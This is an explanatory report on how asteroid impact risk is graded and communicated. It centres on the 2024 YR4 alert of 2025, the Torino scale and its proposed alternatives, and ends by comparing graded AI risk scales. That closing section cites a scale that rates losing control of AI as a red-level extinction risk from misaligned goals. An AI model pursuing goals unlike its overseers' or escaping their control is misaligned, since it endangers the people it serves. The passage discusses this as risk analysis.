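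On 13 April 2029 Apophis will pass about 38,000 km from Earth's centre, closer than the satellites that relay television signals. On average, an object this large comes this close less than once in 800 years. People in Europe, Africa and Asia will be able to see it without a telescope, and Giorgini and colleagues expect radar to show details a few metres across. NASA has renamed its OSIRIS-REx spacecraft OSIRIS-APEX and redirected it towards the asteroid, and ESA has planned a probe called Ramses to arrive before the flyby. Scientists want to see whether Earth's gravity changes the asteroid's spin or disturbs its surface.

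## The 2024 YR4 alert of early 2025

The Apophis alert came at Christmas and ended within days, but asteroid 2024 YR4, about 60 metres wide, stayed at Torino level 3 for more than three weeks in January and February 2025, when newsrooms were fully staffed. The ATLAS survey's telescope in Chile had found it on 27 December 2024, two days after it passed Earth at about twice the Moon's distance, so it was already moving away and fading.

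*Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Borzych, 2025) is the fullest record of what followed. Borzych, a US Air Force colonel on a fellowship at NASA's planetary defence office, interviewed 36 specialists and went through about 900 e-mails. Soon after the discovery, Sentry, NEODyS and ESA's newer system, Aegis, all found a possible impact on 22 December 2032, with a probability of about 0.05%. Their figures differed by less than 20%, but this was enough to put the asteroid at Torino level 0 in Sentry and level 1 in the other two systems.

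All three teams agreed on 27 January that the probability of impact had passed 1%, which moved the asteroid from level 1 to level 3. The probability peaked on 18 February, after JPL added two new positions. NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) gives 1.5% for 19 February, and BBC Sky at Night Magazine (2025) gives 0.28% for 20 February. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), a UN-endorsed group of observatories and space agencies, issued the all-clear on 24 February, with the probability at 1 in 26,000 (IAWN, 2025).

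| Date | Chance of impact in 2032 | Torino level |
|---|---|---|
| 27 December | about 0.05% | 0 (Sentry), 1 (Aegis and NEODyS) |
| about 21 January | 0.5% (JPL), 0.89% (NEODyS), 0.99% (ESA) | 1 |
| 27 January | just over 1% | 3 |
| 29 January | 1.3% | 3 |
| 18 February | 3.1% (JPL), 2.8% (ESA), 2.3% (NEODyS) | 3 |
| 19 February | 1.5% | 3 |
| 20 February | 0.28% | 1 |
| 24 February | 0.004% | 0 |

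### Why it took so long

Archived images had ended the Apophis alert in four days, so astronomers searched old images for 2024 YR4 too. The best chance was 2016, when the asteroid had last been fairly bright. Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues (2026), in *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4*, describe four frames that a telescope on Mount Lemmon, Arizona, took that September. The frames covered the part of the sky where the asteroid must have been if it was going to hit Earth in 2032. Several people searched them and found nothing, but the asteroid would have been barely bright enough to show up, so this did little to rule out an impact.

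Another proposed sighting, from 2018, was rejected by the teams because the asteroid would have been far too faint. This caution was sensible after the errors with Apophis. *2024 YR4* (2026) identified possible sightings in other 2016 images a year after the threat to Earth had ended.

Radar could have settled the question much sooner. NASA's Goldstone antenna could have observed the asteroid until about 29 December, but the asteroid had not yet clearly reached level 1 and the operators were away for the holidays. The larger Arecibo telescope, which had helped correct the calculated orbit of Apophis, collapsed in 2020. According to Borzych, Arecibo alone could have determined the asteroid's 2032 position by 2 January as precisely as optical telescopes did by May. Lance Benner, a radar specialist at JPL, thought Arecibo would have had a reasonable chance of keeping the asteroid from reaching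 level 3, the highest rating in twenty years.

### Level 3 at any plausible size

Astronomers estimated the asteroid's diameter from its brightness alone, at 40 to 90 metres. At standard density and the impact speed of 17 km/s that Borzych gives, a 40-metre asteroid would release about 3 MT and a 90-metre one about 34 MT. Both energies lie between 1 and 100 MT, where the Torino scale assigns level 3 to any impact probability from 1% to 99%. At the same density and speed, any diameter from about 28 to 128 metres would have given the same level. Borzych says level 3 requires a diameter of more than 50 metres, but the scale has no such condition.

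The largest uncertainty in the data, the asteroid's size, therefore did not affect the level, but the level also did not reflect how much the potential damage depended on size. The lower energy is at the bottom of the range for the 1908 Tunguska explosion. For the larger sizes, IAWN's *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025) warned of blast damage up to 50 km from the impact. The James Webb Space Telescope measured the asteroid's heat on 26 March, a month after the threat had passed, and narrowed the diameter to between 53 and 67 metres.

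### The first asteroid to merit public attention

2024 YR4 was the first asteroid for which the Torino scale's official text recommended attention by the public and officials, because its possible impact was just under eight years away. The text had not recommended this for Apophis, whose possible impact was more than ten years away.

Even specialists did not always pass on that advice. ESA's *Newsletter February 2025* (2025) described the asteroid as "meriting attention by astronomers", which is the heading for level 3, but left out the clause about the public and officials. The Planetary Society's *Should you be worried about Asteroid 2024 YR4?* did tell readers that officials should pay attention. People quote the heading, which gives the wrong impression when the possible impact date is close.

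The advice also changed abruptly when the probability fell to 0.28% on 20 February. The asteroid dropped to level 1, which meant it officially no longer merited public attention. The estimated probability of impact was still more than five times what it had been in December. But by then the direction of change mattered more, and JPL's simulations showed that the probability was unlikely to rise again.

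### What officials did

IAWN issues a warning when an object wider than about 10 metres has more than a 1% chance of hitting Earth. An asteroid like the one that exploded over Chelyabinsk, with that chance of impact, would require a notice to the United Nations even though it would be at level 0 on the Torino scale.

Kelly Fast, NASA's acting planetary defence officer, notified other US agencies by e-mail on 28 January, writing "This is not an exercise." IAWN sent its notice the following evening, its first outside an exercise, and the UN passed it to member states on 30 January. The notice gave the probability of impact as 1.3% and listed the regions an impact might affect, from the eastern Pacific across South America and Africa to South Asia.

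IAWN also forecast that by the time the asteroid faded from view in April, the impact probability could climb to "a couple tens of percent" or, more likely, fall back below 1%. This is more useful than the Torino text, which covers only where the rating will probably end up, because it prepares people for a rise. IAWN's steering committee met in Vienna on 4 February and agreed to write again if the probability passed 10%, at which point countries should start planning on the ground; if it fell below 1%; or if it was still above 1% when the asteroid faded.

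The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group, a separate body, brings together the space agencies that would have to deflect an asteroid. Its guidelines suggest studying possible missions when an object wider than 50 metres has more than a 1% chance of hitting Earth within 50 years. 2024 YR4 probably met all three conditions, but on 5 February the group decided it was too early for specific recommendations and put off the question until late April or May, unless the threat increased before then.

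The argument for waiting was that the threat would most likely disappear and that little time would be lost if it didn't. But the asteroid would not be visible again until June 2028, four and a half years before the possible impact. Scientific American's *A Near-Miss with a City-Killer Asteroid Highlights Gaps in Earth’s Defenses* quotes Juan Luis Cano of ESA as calling it potentially "a delicate case", because deflecting it in under eight years could have stretched existing technology to its limits. Brent Barbee of NASA later found that a spacecraft could in theory have launched in December 2025 and arrived in February 2027, but he concluded that nobody could currently prepare one so quickly.

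Waiting seems right for an asteroid with a 97% to 99% chance of missing, especially since planners could work informally in the meantime, and some did. The decision would have been much harder if the asteroid had faded from view with a 10% chance of impact, though its Torino level would still have been 3.

Most of the effort went into observing. Micheli and colleagues count 504 observations by 63 stations in under six months. In January, telescopes about two metres across did much of the observing. The full Moon stopped observations from 9 to 15 February, and afterwards the asteroid was so faint that only much larger telescopes could usefully follow it. IAWN helped observers share their schedules to avoid both duplicating work and relying on a single observatory. ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* credits observations by the Very Large Telescope in Chile with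 halving the impact probability on 19 February.

Many specialists had learned about 2024 YR4 too late to study it while it was bright. NASA has since experimented with automatic alerts when an object reaches level 1. It first tried them in April 2025 for 2025 FA22, which returned to level 0 a few days later. The alerts give the lowest Torino levels a practical use that Binzel hadn't planned.

### How the press used the number

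Reporters usually gave the level next to the percentage. Good Morning America accurately reported a 3.1% chance and a rating of "three out of 10", but a hurried reader could easily mistake the rating for a 30% probability. Kluger (2025), in *Do You Need to Worry About an Asteroid Hitting Earth?*, for Time, explained that level 3 meant possible local destruction, not a global catastrophe. NewsNation's *Asteroid heading toward Earth?* (2025) included the level in its opening key points.

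The percentage made the news because it kept changing. JPL's figure roughly tripled between 27 January and 18 February while the Torino level stayed the same, and headlines announced that the odds had doubled or risen again. Borzych found that news outlets commonly asked why the probability kept changing, and Scientific American described an "increasingly befuddled public". The Torino level worked as Binzel designed it, but because it didn't change for three weeks, reporters had nothing new to write about it.

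On 18 February, NASA noted that 2024 YR4's 3.1% impact probability was the highest it had ever recorded for an object of this size or larger. Felton (2025), in *Latest NASA Observations Make Asteroid 2024 YR4 The Most Dangerous*, for IFLScience, took this to mean that it was the most dangerous asteroid since tracking began. But on both the Torino and Palermo scales it was less dangerous than Apophis, which had a slightly lower peak probability but more than a hundred times the expected energy.

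The Independent made the opposite error, taking the asteroid's negative Palermo value to mean that Earth was at greater risk from another, unknown object. That is true only if the scale's background rate is right, and that rate is probably too high.

An amateur scientist posted a fairly accurate map of where the asteroid might strike. One newspaper redrew it so that the strike zone crossed several more countries, and some minor papers copied the error.

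### Whether people worried

There seems to be no published study of how worried people were about 2024 YR4, how often they searched for it or how the press covered it overall. Borzych comes closest. He counted more than 75 news reports in four weeks and examined 70 major articles, but he cites the 70 mainly to show that they gave NASA and ESA due credit. He gives no figures to support his judgement that most coverage was factual, and he was working for the office whose messaging he was assessing.

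The other evidence is weaker. ESA's first page on the asteroid has had about 192,000 views, and NASA's posts on X had hundreds of thousands each, but these figures measure interest, not worry. KTLA, a Los Angeles television station, reported that the "hype" had "raised the fears of many", but gave no evidence for this.

Wier and McAleavy (2026) note in *Preparedness Stakeholder Perception of Near-Earth Object Risk* that little research exists on what the public thinks of asteroid risk. Their planned study may provide better evidence. From spring 2027, they plan to interview emergency managers and asteroid specialists, then use the answers to design an online questionnaire for the public. Participants will be recalling the 2025 alert two years later, so the study can't show how they felt at the time.

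### Openness and anxiety

Binzel gave many interviews during the alert. He told Live Science that astronomers can't hide their discoveries, and that it was "perfectly natural" for the odds to "bounce around a bit". He told Felton that nature "already has settled the question" and that astronomers didn't know the answer yet. In November he spoke to New Scientist (2025) about scientists' moral responsibility to ensure that threats are found and dealt with. In his view, some unnecessary anxiety has to be accepted for the sake of openness. Astronomers can reduce it by publishing the odds with context, and people will get used to seeing such numbers rise and then disappear.

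Toshi Hirabayashi, an asteroid researcher, was less satisfied. In Georgia Tech's *How Do Scientists Calculate the Probability That an Asteroid Could Hit Earth?* (2025), he recalls the questions he got from students and colleagues, and concludes that the public received accurate figures without enough help interpreting them. He suggests waiting for more data before announcing a possible impact, or devising new measures.

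New measures might help, but waiting would probably have failed here. The observations were public, so anyone with the right software could calculate the odds, and the amateur's map shows that people did. If the agencies had stayed silent until 20 February, others would have publicized the odds without them.

A blog post, *Scaling Surprise in the Southern Skies*, objects to the way many experts reassured the public by saying that they expected the probability to fall to zero. It argues that this only restates a 97% chance of a miss, and that in the other 3% of cases the probability would have climbed towards 100%. The objection is fair against anyone who said that the probability *would* fall, but the official text for level 3 correctly uses the words "most likely". Live Science was too generous in concluding that the Torino scale had predicted the outcome all along, because a miss was very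 likely anyway.

The agencies were also less open about what would happen if the asteroid hit. ESA advised its partners to share known facts openly, avoid speculation and point out that a 1% chance of impact means a 99% chance of no impact. NASA asked outside groups not to publish maps of the places at risk. Patrick Michel, who leads ESA's Hera mission to study asteroid deflection, told Scientific American that the difficulty of deflecting 2024 YR4 was "something we didn't really say to the public", because experts were pretty sure that the risk would go away. The Independent told readers in a caption that NASA's 2022 DART test had proved that Earth could redirect this asteroid, but Michel thought that a mission, though feasible, would leave no room for error.

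The public heard the probability of an impact but not how little time there would be to act. Leaving this out kept people calmer, and nobody came to harm. But the short time to act is the main reason a close date matters, and the close date is why level 3 merited public attention.

### The Moon

After observations ruled out an impact with Earth, some of the remaining possible orbits still hit the Moon. The chance that 2024 YR4 would hit the Moon on 22 December 2032 was 1.7% on 24 February 2025 and 3.8% by early April. A last measurement by the Webb telescope in May raised it to 4.3%, higher than the probability for Earth had ever been.

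Neither the Torino nor the Palermo scale applies to the Moon, and Borzych notes that IAWN and NASA's planetary defence office have no instructions to monitor lunar impacts. The asteroid therefore had a Torino level of 0 despite a 4.3% chance of hitting the Moon. That rating makes sense because the scale measures danger to people on the ground, and debris from the Moon would burn up in the atmosphere. But Micheli and colleagues point out that debris could threaten spacecraft orbiting Earth or the Moon, and no public scale covers that risk.

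Without a level or official wording, the press had only the percentage and experts' descriptions. Ed Lu, a former astronaut at the B612 Foundation, predicted an explosion visible to the naked eye and a crater 1.2 miles wide. Early in the alert, James wrote in *Asteroid 2024 YR4*, a discussion on the British Astronomical Association's forum, "Apparently, if you live on the Moon, you should now be very afraid." He complained that journalists had exaggerated an astronomer's reasonable remarks about the Moon with each retelling.

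Most astronomers expected to wait until 2028 to learn whether 2024 YR4 would hit the Moon in 2032. However, a team found two short periods in February 2026 when the Webb telescope might detect the asteroid against stars with precisely known positions, and Webb detected it on 18 and 26 February. The new orbit ruled out a lunar impact in 2032, and ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon* (2026) puts the miss distance at more than 20,000 km. *Thermophysical characterization of the potentially hazardous near-Earth object 2024 YR4* (Farnocchia, 2026) reports that the same data exclude any impact on Earth or the Moon for at least a century.

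ScienceAlert's *It's Official* (2026) quotes a magazine editor's apology to "fans of big lunar explosions". But on 28 September 2026, seven months after the observations, the Bangladeshi news site bdnews24 still ran the uncorrected claim in a story headlined *Earth is in the clear, but 'city killer' asteroid could still hit the moon* (2026).

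## Whether people understand graded warnings, and the alternatives to probability

Ten years before the changing impact probability of asteroid 2024 YR4 made headlines, a group of experts advised astronomers to grade asteroids for the public without using probability. They met in Broomfield, Colorado, in September 2014, at the request of IAWN, which was then new. Secure World Foundation hosted the invitation-only meeting, which lasted a day and a half, and described it in *Asteroid Impact Risk Communication Workshop* (2014).

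The participants included asteroid scientists, emergency managers and specialists in risk communication. They concluded that "quantitative and probabilistic scales are of limited value" for people without expertise, according to slides by IAWN (2016), and that descriptions of what an impact would do might work better. The journalist Leonard David lists their six recommendations in *Asteroid Impact Threat* (2014). Most were practical, such as hiring a communications officer and setting up a website. The participants also asked IAWN to develop a new scale without probabilities and suggested it consider one, the Broomfield Hazard Scale.

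José Luis Galache, an astronomer at the Minor Planet Center, put the workshop's finding more bluntly in a slide for IAWN's steering committee, writing that the public "doesn't understand probabilistic scales" (Galache, 2014). That may be true, but a short discussion among experts can't establish it, and IAWN had no test of readers to check the workshop's judgement against.

### Grading the damage

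The Broomfield scale grades the damage an object would do if it hit. Galache told David that a warning should tell the people affected whether to expect a light show, a sonic boom, a shock wave or something worse. Which of these happens depends on the object's size, composition, strength, speed and angle of entry, and on where it comes down.

A scale of this kind suits an object that is certain or nearly certain to hit. It is much less useful in the usual case, when astronomers don't yet know whether an object will hit. 2024 YR4 would have had the same grade at its discovery, at the height of the alert and after the all-clear, because its size didn't change, so someone would still have had to tell the public how likely an impact was.

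In *Airburst Warning and Response* (2011), Mark Boslough, a physicist at Sandia National Laboratories, argues that the next destructive impact has a more than 99% chance of being an airburst, an explosion in the atmosphere that leaves no large crater. Planetary defence usually aims to save the largest number of lives, which favours preparing to deflect big asteroids. Boslough thinks planners should give more weight to the chance of saving any lives at all, which favours warning people about small asteroids.

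Boslough later proposed an airburst hazard scale for cities, modelled on hurricane warnings, as National Geographic (2013) reported eight months after the Chelyabinsk explosion. The advice given with such a warning can be very simple. David reports Boslough's point that telling people to stay away from windows would have prevented many of the injuries at Chelyabinsk. Astronomers had about 20 hours' notice of 2008 TC3, enough time to broadcast that advice. The Torino scale would have rated both 2008 TC3 and the Chelyabinsk object 0, so Boslough's scale covers a gap that Binzel left deliberately.

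In a 2016 internal study for the European Space Agency (listed in ESA 2016), F. Stadler, a graduate student, compared the scales that asteroid, tsunami and earthquake specialists use, described their shortcomings and proposed an eleven-step update to the Broomfield scale. IAWN's *Supporting Documents* still lists the report, with a note that many people think his scale would serve the public better than the Torino and Palermo scales.

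In February 2020, Tim Spahr, a former director of the Minor Planet Center, proposed another scale in *The -------- Impact Scale* (Spahr 2020). It grades impacts from 0 to 10 by how often impacts of each size happen. A daily fireball is a 1, Chelyabinsk is a 5 (a once-in-a-century event), and a once-in-a-billion-years catastrophe is a 10. Colleagues suggested naming the scale after Eugene and Carolyn Shoemaker, pioneers of asteroid searches. Spahr also wanted to replace megatons with a unit called the Chelyabinsk, about half a megaton, because comparisons with nuclear weapons make people think of radiation, which asteroid impacts don't release.

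Rarity is easier to picture than energy, but the grades on Spahr's scale depend on impact rates that astronomers still dispute. A 10 MT object like 2024 YR4 would be closer to a 5 using the Palermo formula's rate, and closer to a 6 using the lower rate from Brown and colleagues. The scale also doesn't indicate whether a particular asteroid will hit.

### Counting expected deaths

Clemens Rumpf, then a doctoral student at the University of Southampton, kept probability in the calculation but changed what it was multiplied by. Rumpf, Lewis and Atkinson, in *Population Vulnerability Models for Asteroid Impact Risk Assessment*, object that the Torino and Palermo scales use energy as a stand-in for harm, although the same energy would kill far more people near a large city than in a desert. They define risk as

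risk = probability × exposure × vulnerability

Exposure is the number of people in an area, and vulnerability is the fraction of them that the impact would kill.

Rumpf's software, ARMOR, calculates the expected number of deaths from a possible asteroid impact. It combines the probability of impact at each point in the strip of Earth's surface where the asteroid could land with a world population map whose cells are 4.6 km wide. For each cell, it estimates the strength of seven effects, including wind, heat and tsunami, and the chance that a person there would survive all of them. It then adds up the results. In *Utilizing Risk to Define Thresholds for Impact Threat Response Actions*, Rumpf, Lewis and Atkinson (2016) demonstrated the method to the UN-endorsed asteroid groups using a 120-metre object that had a 1 in 327,000 chance of hitting Earth. The impact would kill about 19,400 people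 on average, so the expected number of deaths was 0.06.

Estimates of the fraction of people killed are partly guesswork, because nobody has data on people caught in a large airburst. For wind as strong as a weak tornado (38 to 49 metres per second), *Global Impact Risk of Known Asteroids* (Rumpf, Lewis and Atkinson, 2015) assumes that 2.2% of the people exposed would die. The later paper on vulnerability assumes 0.15%, about a fifteenth as many. Neither figure is unreasonable, but any public casualty estimate would carry uncertainties of this kind.

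Rumpf (2016), in *Asteroid Impact Risk*, his thesis, turns the idea into the Southampton Asteroid Risk Scale. The basic version does not use the impact location. It takes N, the average number of deaths from an asteroid of a given diameter landing anywhere on Earth, and calculates

rating = N × p × w

where p is the impact probability and w is a weight for urgency. The weight is 100/t², with t the number of years until the impact, and it can't exceed 5. It is therefore 1 at ten years and 0.25 at twenty. The thesis compares several real and invented cases.

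| Case | Diameter | Probability | Years away | Torino level | Southampton rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented, large | 140 m | 10% | 10 | 4 | 2,200 |
| Apophis at its peak | 325 m | 2.7% | 25 | 4 | 776 |
| Invented, like Tunguska | 40 m | 10% | 5 | 3 | 299 |
| 2002 NT7 | 2,000 m | 1 in a million | 17 | 1 | 26 |
| Invented, like Chelyabinsk | 19 m | 10% | 5 | 0 | 3 |

The scale improves on the Torino scale by registering small objects that could hurt people and by accounting for the date of the possible impact. By the same formula, 2024 YR4 would have scored a little over 400 at its peak, more than half of Apophis's score, although its expected energy was less than a hundredth of Apophis's.

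The rating for NT7 seems to be wrong, however. Rumpf limits N for very large asteroids to the world's population, but he gives that as 7.4 × 10⁷ (74 million) instead of 7.4 billion. The rating of 26 matches the lower figure. With the correct population, NT7 would score about 2,600 and move to the top of the table. That would be too high, because a two-kilometre asteroid would not kill everyone, and Rumpf warns that his results only support the formula up to 400 metres. Still, the largest, least likely impacts can easily dominate a ranking by expected deaths.

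Rumpf argues that people naturally grasp expected casualties, whereas Torino and Palermo values are abstract, but this is doubtful. The rating of 776 for Apophis includes a weight of 0.16, so it is not a number of deaths. Without the weight, the expected number of deaths was about 4,850, but Apophis would either miss and kill nobody or hit and kill something like 180,000 people. A headline about 776 expected deaths would mislead readers at least as badly as one about a level 4.

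Officials could make better use of the number. In ESA's *Asteroids* (2016), Rumpf compares this to flood planning, in which governments send out responders and sandbags once the risk passes a threshold. For an asteroid, successive thresholds might trigger extra telescope time, a scouting spacecraft and a deflection mission. Even for that purpose, Boslough (2019) considers the usual measure, expected fatalities per year, "both flawed and confusing". It omits famine, war and economic collapse, which might cause most of the harm after a large impact, though he concedes that it is fairly easy to estimate.

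### Why the Torino scale is still in use

IAWN does not seem to have adopted any of these scales. Its steering committee had not reviewed or endorsed the workshop's results when David reported them. In November 2015 Linda Billings, who had co-led the workshop, wrote in *Communication Planning* (Billings, 2015) that the committee was still collecting feedback and that work was still needed on assessing risk without statistics. Two days later Landis and Spahr (2015), in *Communications Guidelines*, presented the new scale to the space agencies as a recommendation. By 2020 Spahr was proposing a different scale, which he called "still under construction", and said he had no power to make anyone use it. Rumpf had also told the UN-endorsed groups that his system was not ready for automatic use.

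When IAWN issued its first real warning, for 2024 YR4, it followed the workshop's advice and described the possible blast damage in words, but it still gave the probability as a percentage.

The Torino scale has survived partly because it came first. Chapman and Mulligan (2002), in *NEO Impact Hazard Scales in the Context of Other Hazard Scales*, recommended that all astronomers use one simple public scale and keep its outward form for decades, even if they adjusted the calculations behind it. They thought it should also indicate how a prudent person would react. Because the Torino scale had already been in the press for several years, they preferred improving its advice to replacing it. They may have overestimated how established it was, since *Asteroid Threat Scale Revised* reported in 2005 that the media hardly used it.

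A Torino level also takes little computation, because Sentry and its European counterparts already produce the only inputs it needs, a probability and an energy for every possible impact. A casualty estimate for a particular asteroid needs a map of where it might fall, which changes with each new observation.

Chapman and Mulligan also thought that seismologists had shown how to manage several scales, by arguing about them among themselves and giving the public a simpler account. This worked less well in Italy after an earthquake destroyed the town of Amatrice in August 2016. Perozzi (2016), in *The Near-Earth Asteroid Risk Communication Days Report*, describes the dispute that followed. Italy's geophysics institute put the magnitude at 6.0 and the US Geological Survey put it at 6.2, because they used different methods. People claimed online that the institute had lowered its figure so that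 the government could avoid paying compensation, which supposedly began at 6.1. That threshold had appeared in a 2012 bill, but parliament had dropped it.

Asteroid monitoring has the same weakness. The monitoring systems first disagreed over whether 2024 YR4 was at level 0 or 1, and nobody minded because nothing depended on the level. If governments tied money or evacuation orders to a level, as Rumpf's thresholds might, such small disagreements could look like manipulation.

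### What readers make of words and numbers

No published experiment seems to have shown people a Torino level and measured what they understood. Wier and McAleavy's planned survey may help, but the closest thing to a trial so far is the exercise specialists run at planetary defence conferences. In 2015 participants played politicians, journalists and members of the public as an invented asteroid headed for Dhaka, Bangladesh. Perozzi observes that the disaster maps stayed freely available online and that nobody used them to spread a doomsday story. That is mildly reassuring about hoaxes, but people's reactions to an asteroid they know is fictional don't show how they would react to a real one.

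Research on other hazards somewhat supports the workshop's worry about numbers, but gives less support to its remedy. Juanchich (2024), in a talk on climate risk, cites a 1990 study by Erev and Cohen which found that people like to receive numbers, such as a 20% chance, but prefer to use words when speaking themselves. Even doctors prefer words. If the same holds for asteroids, a scale without numbers would suit the astronomers better than their audience. But a survey of preferences can't show whether people understand the numbers they like to receive.

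The largest experiment on how people understand words for probability tested phrases used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assigns each phrase a numerical range, such as under 10% for "very unlikely". Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014), in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, gave sentences containing these phrases to volunteers in 24 countries and asked what probabilities they conveyed. People's answers were closer to 50% than the panel intended, so they took unlikely events to be more likely than the panel meant. Their answers were closer to the panel's ranges when the numbers appeared next to the phrase.

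For asteroids this error would exaggerate the danger. The problem is also worse, because most asteroid impact probabilities are far smaller than any the panel's phrases distinguish. Its lowest category, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything under 1%, including both a 1 in 60,000 chance and the 1 in 300 chance that JPL first published for Apophis. The phrase alone doesn't show the difference, which is a good reason to print the number or use a level that depends on it.

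Craig (2025), in *Communicating Uncertain Climate Futures*, reviewed earlier literature reviews and found that bar charts and icon arrays (grids of small figures, some of them coloured in) helped people understand risks. Most of the reviews came from health research, and most of the evidence was North American or European. An icon array can show 3 people in 100 who will have a side effect, and could have shown the peak impact probability for 2024 YR4 just as well, but a chance of 1 in 60,000 would need 60,000 figures.

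In his report, Perozzi recommends everyday comparisons for numbers this small. Earth orbits the Sun at about 29 km a second, so it takes about seven minutes to travel its own width. He asks readers to imagine a level crossing where a train passes once a year and takes seven minutes to clear it. A driver who crossed at a random moment would have about a 1 in 75,000 chance of meeting the train. The comparison explains well why an asteroid can cross Earth's path and still almost certainly miss, but it applies to asteroids in general, and astronomers would need a different one for a particular asteroid.

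A level on a scale shows where a risk sits between a bottom and a top, which a bare probability doesn't. Sandman, Weinstein and Miller (1994), in *High risk or low*, studied this with risk ladders, diagrams that rank exposures to something harmful, such as radon gas, from low to high. People rated the same risk as more threatening when it appeared higher up the ladder. By this logic, 2024 YR4's rating of "three out of 10" on the Torino scale would probably have looked worse on Binzel's first version, which ended at 5. Experiments like this one can compare designs fairly because they assign people to versions at random. But they measure reactions to an imagined risk, and they can't show how people would read a tenth alert after nine had passed without harm.

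### The terrorism colour code

The United States faced that problem for years after March 2002, when the government introduced the Homeland Security Advisory System, which graded the threat of terrorism as green, blue, yellow, orange or red. The presidential directive behind it defined risk much as Binzel had, as the probability of an attack together with its gravity. But officials had no equation for combining the two, so they chose a colour by judging how credible, specific and well corroborated their intelligence was.

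The national level began at yellow and never went lower, so the two lowest levels went unused. Officials raised it to orange five times by the end of 2003 and brought it back down each time. They used red once, in August 2006, for flights from Britain. The evidence was usually secret, so nobody outside the government could check whether an orange month had been more dangerous than a yellow one.

People also didn't know what to do in response to a colour. In February 2003 officials suggested keeping duct tape and plastic sheeting at home in case of a chemical attack, and shoppers cleared them off the shelves. Chapman and Mulligan noted that the Red Cross had issued separate advice for individuals, families, neighbourhoods, businesses and schools. They thought the Torino scale also failed to tell people what to do and suggested adding the same kind of advice, which Binzel's later rewording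 only partly supplied.

A task force that reviewed the terrorism system in 2009 found that the public was at best indifferent to it and at worst had lost confidence in it. In April 2011 the government replaced it with written alerts that describe the particular threat, recommend steps to take and expire on a stated date. The Torino scale has a better foundation because anyone with the observations and suitable software can recalculate a level. When 2024 YR4 fell from 3 to 0, astronomers could show why. We can't tell from the history of the terrorism scale which of its faults did the most damage, because secrecy, vague advice and the absence of attacks occurred together, with no comparison group.

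Officials can also lose trust by reassuring people too much. Before an earthquake killed more than 300 people in L'Aquila, Italy, in April 2009, a government commission met to assess a series of small tremors there. A court convicted seven experts in 2012, finding that reassurances without technical justification had persuaded some of the victims to stay at home. An appeal court cleared six of them in 2014. Perozzi's account of the case is a warning for astronomers, whose official text tells the public not to be concerned. Unlike the Italian experts, astronomers have a calculation to support their advice, though that support is weakest for the largest objects at level 2.

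### Avalanche danger levels

Avalanche forecasts are a better model for clear instructions. During the season, European and North American services publish a daily danger level for each named region, on a five-level scale from low to very high or extreme. The North American scale includes travel advice for each level. At level 3, "considerable", the advice is to evaluate the snow carefully and choose routes cautiously. Travel in avalanche terrain is not recommended at level 4, and people are told to avoid it entirely at level 5.

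Forecasters set the avalanche level from the stability of the snow, the number of places where it could give way and the size of the likely avalanches. They also rely on judgement rather than a formula, so the lack of a formula probably didn't ruin the terrorism scale. Skiers use the avalanche levels because they have a decision to make that day, and because avalanches are common enough for them to see what a 3 or a 4 is like.

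People can misread a graded warning even when its advice is clear. Switzerland's avalanche institute reports that level 3 is in force for about a third of the winter and accounts for about half of the deaths. These figures don't show that level 4 is safer, because level 4 days are rare and fewer people go out on them, perhaps because of the warning. Accident records show what happens when people act on a scale, but researchers can't tell how much the scale changed behaviour without knowing how many people were in the mountains each day.

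*A user perspective on the avalanche danger scale* (Morgan, Haegeli and colleagues, 2023) draws on about 3,200 survey responses from people who ski, climb or otherwise travel in the North American backcountry. The most common view was that danger rises by equal steps from one level to the next, but the scale's designers meant each step to be larger than the last. The respondents had a strong interest in the subject, and many consult the levels every week.

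Newspaper readers who see a Torino level once in twenty years are unlikely to understand it any better. Anyone who assumed the levels were evenly spaced would have thought 2024 YR4, rated level 3, was three-tenths of the way to a global catastrophe. It had about a 3% chance of hitting Earth, and its impact energy would have been one ten-thousandth of the minimum for level 10.

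## Graded scales proposed or used for AI

An avalanche or asteroid scale grades one kind of event, but the "risk level" of AI can refer to the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe, what a model could help someone do, the harm from a past incident, or the task a company uses the system for. Researchers, companies and governments have built graded scales for all four, and the grades need not agree. European law would put a spam filter in its lowest risk category even if the model behind it could help someone make a chemical weapon.

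### The chance of a catastrophe

*Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks Communication Scale* (Turchin and Denkenberger, 2017) proposes the broadest scale, which covers every threat to humanity's survival, from supervolcanoes to AI. The scale was inspired by the Torino scale and has six colours. Each colour represents a range of probabilities that a threat will wipe out humanity within 100 years and a level of preventive effort.

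| Colour | Chance of extinction in 100 years | Matching effort | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | under 0.00001% | Do nothing | The Sun becoming a red giant |
| Green | 0.00001% to 0.001% | Minor tax incentives | An asteroid like the dinosaur-killer |
| Yellow | 0.001% to 0.1% | Major programmes, such as a carbon tax | An extinction-level supervolcano |
| Orange | 0.1% to 10% | Projects on the scale of the Manhattan Project | Full-scale nuclear war |
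| Red | 10% to 100% | Rationing, population control, major regulation | Losing control of AI |
| Purple | Imminent | Extreme war footing | A new Cuban missile crisis |

Most of the bands span a factor of a hundred, because Turchin and Denkenberger think preparations rarely depend on the exact probability. An asteroid with a 5% chance of hitting would call for nearly the same response as one with a 25% chance. Their scale grades whole classes of event, such as all asteroids, known and unknown, while the Torino scale grades one possible impact by one object.

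Nobody can calculate the probability of an AI catastrophe the way astronomers calculate the probability of an asteroid impact, and Turchin and Denkenberger note that expert estimates range from "inevitable" to "impossible". They therefore choose AI's colour by how much prevention it needs, which they think people can judge without knowing the probability. In a forum post about the paper, they suggest that a group of experts should weigh the available information and tell the public and policymakers that AI is a red risk, a pandemic is yellow and asteroids are green.

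This reverses the order of the Torino scale, in which astronomers calculate the level first and the advice follows from it. If experts pick the colour by deciding how much effort AI deserves, the colour can't serve as a reason for the effort. The pairing is also awkward for AI because the effort that goes with red includes rationing and population control, and the paper doesn't argue that AI calls for either.

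A second table in the paper, which accounts for the size of the catastrophe, gives a rough 1% to 10% chance that AI with goals unlike ours will destroy all life on Earth in the next 100 years if nobody tries to prevent it. For human extinction, that range would be orange. Turchin and Denkenberger allow experts to raise a colour for severity or urgency, which presumably explains the red rating for AI, but a reader who looked up red would find a chance of at least 10%.

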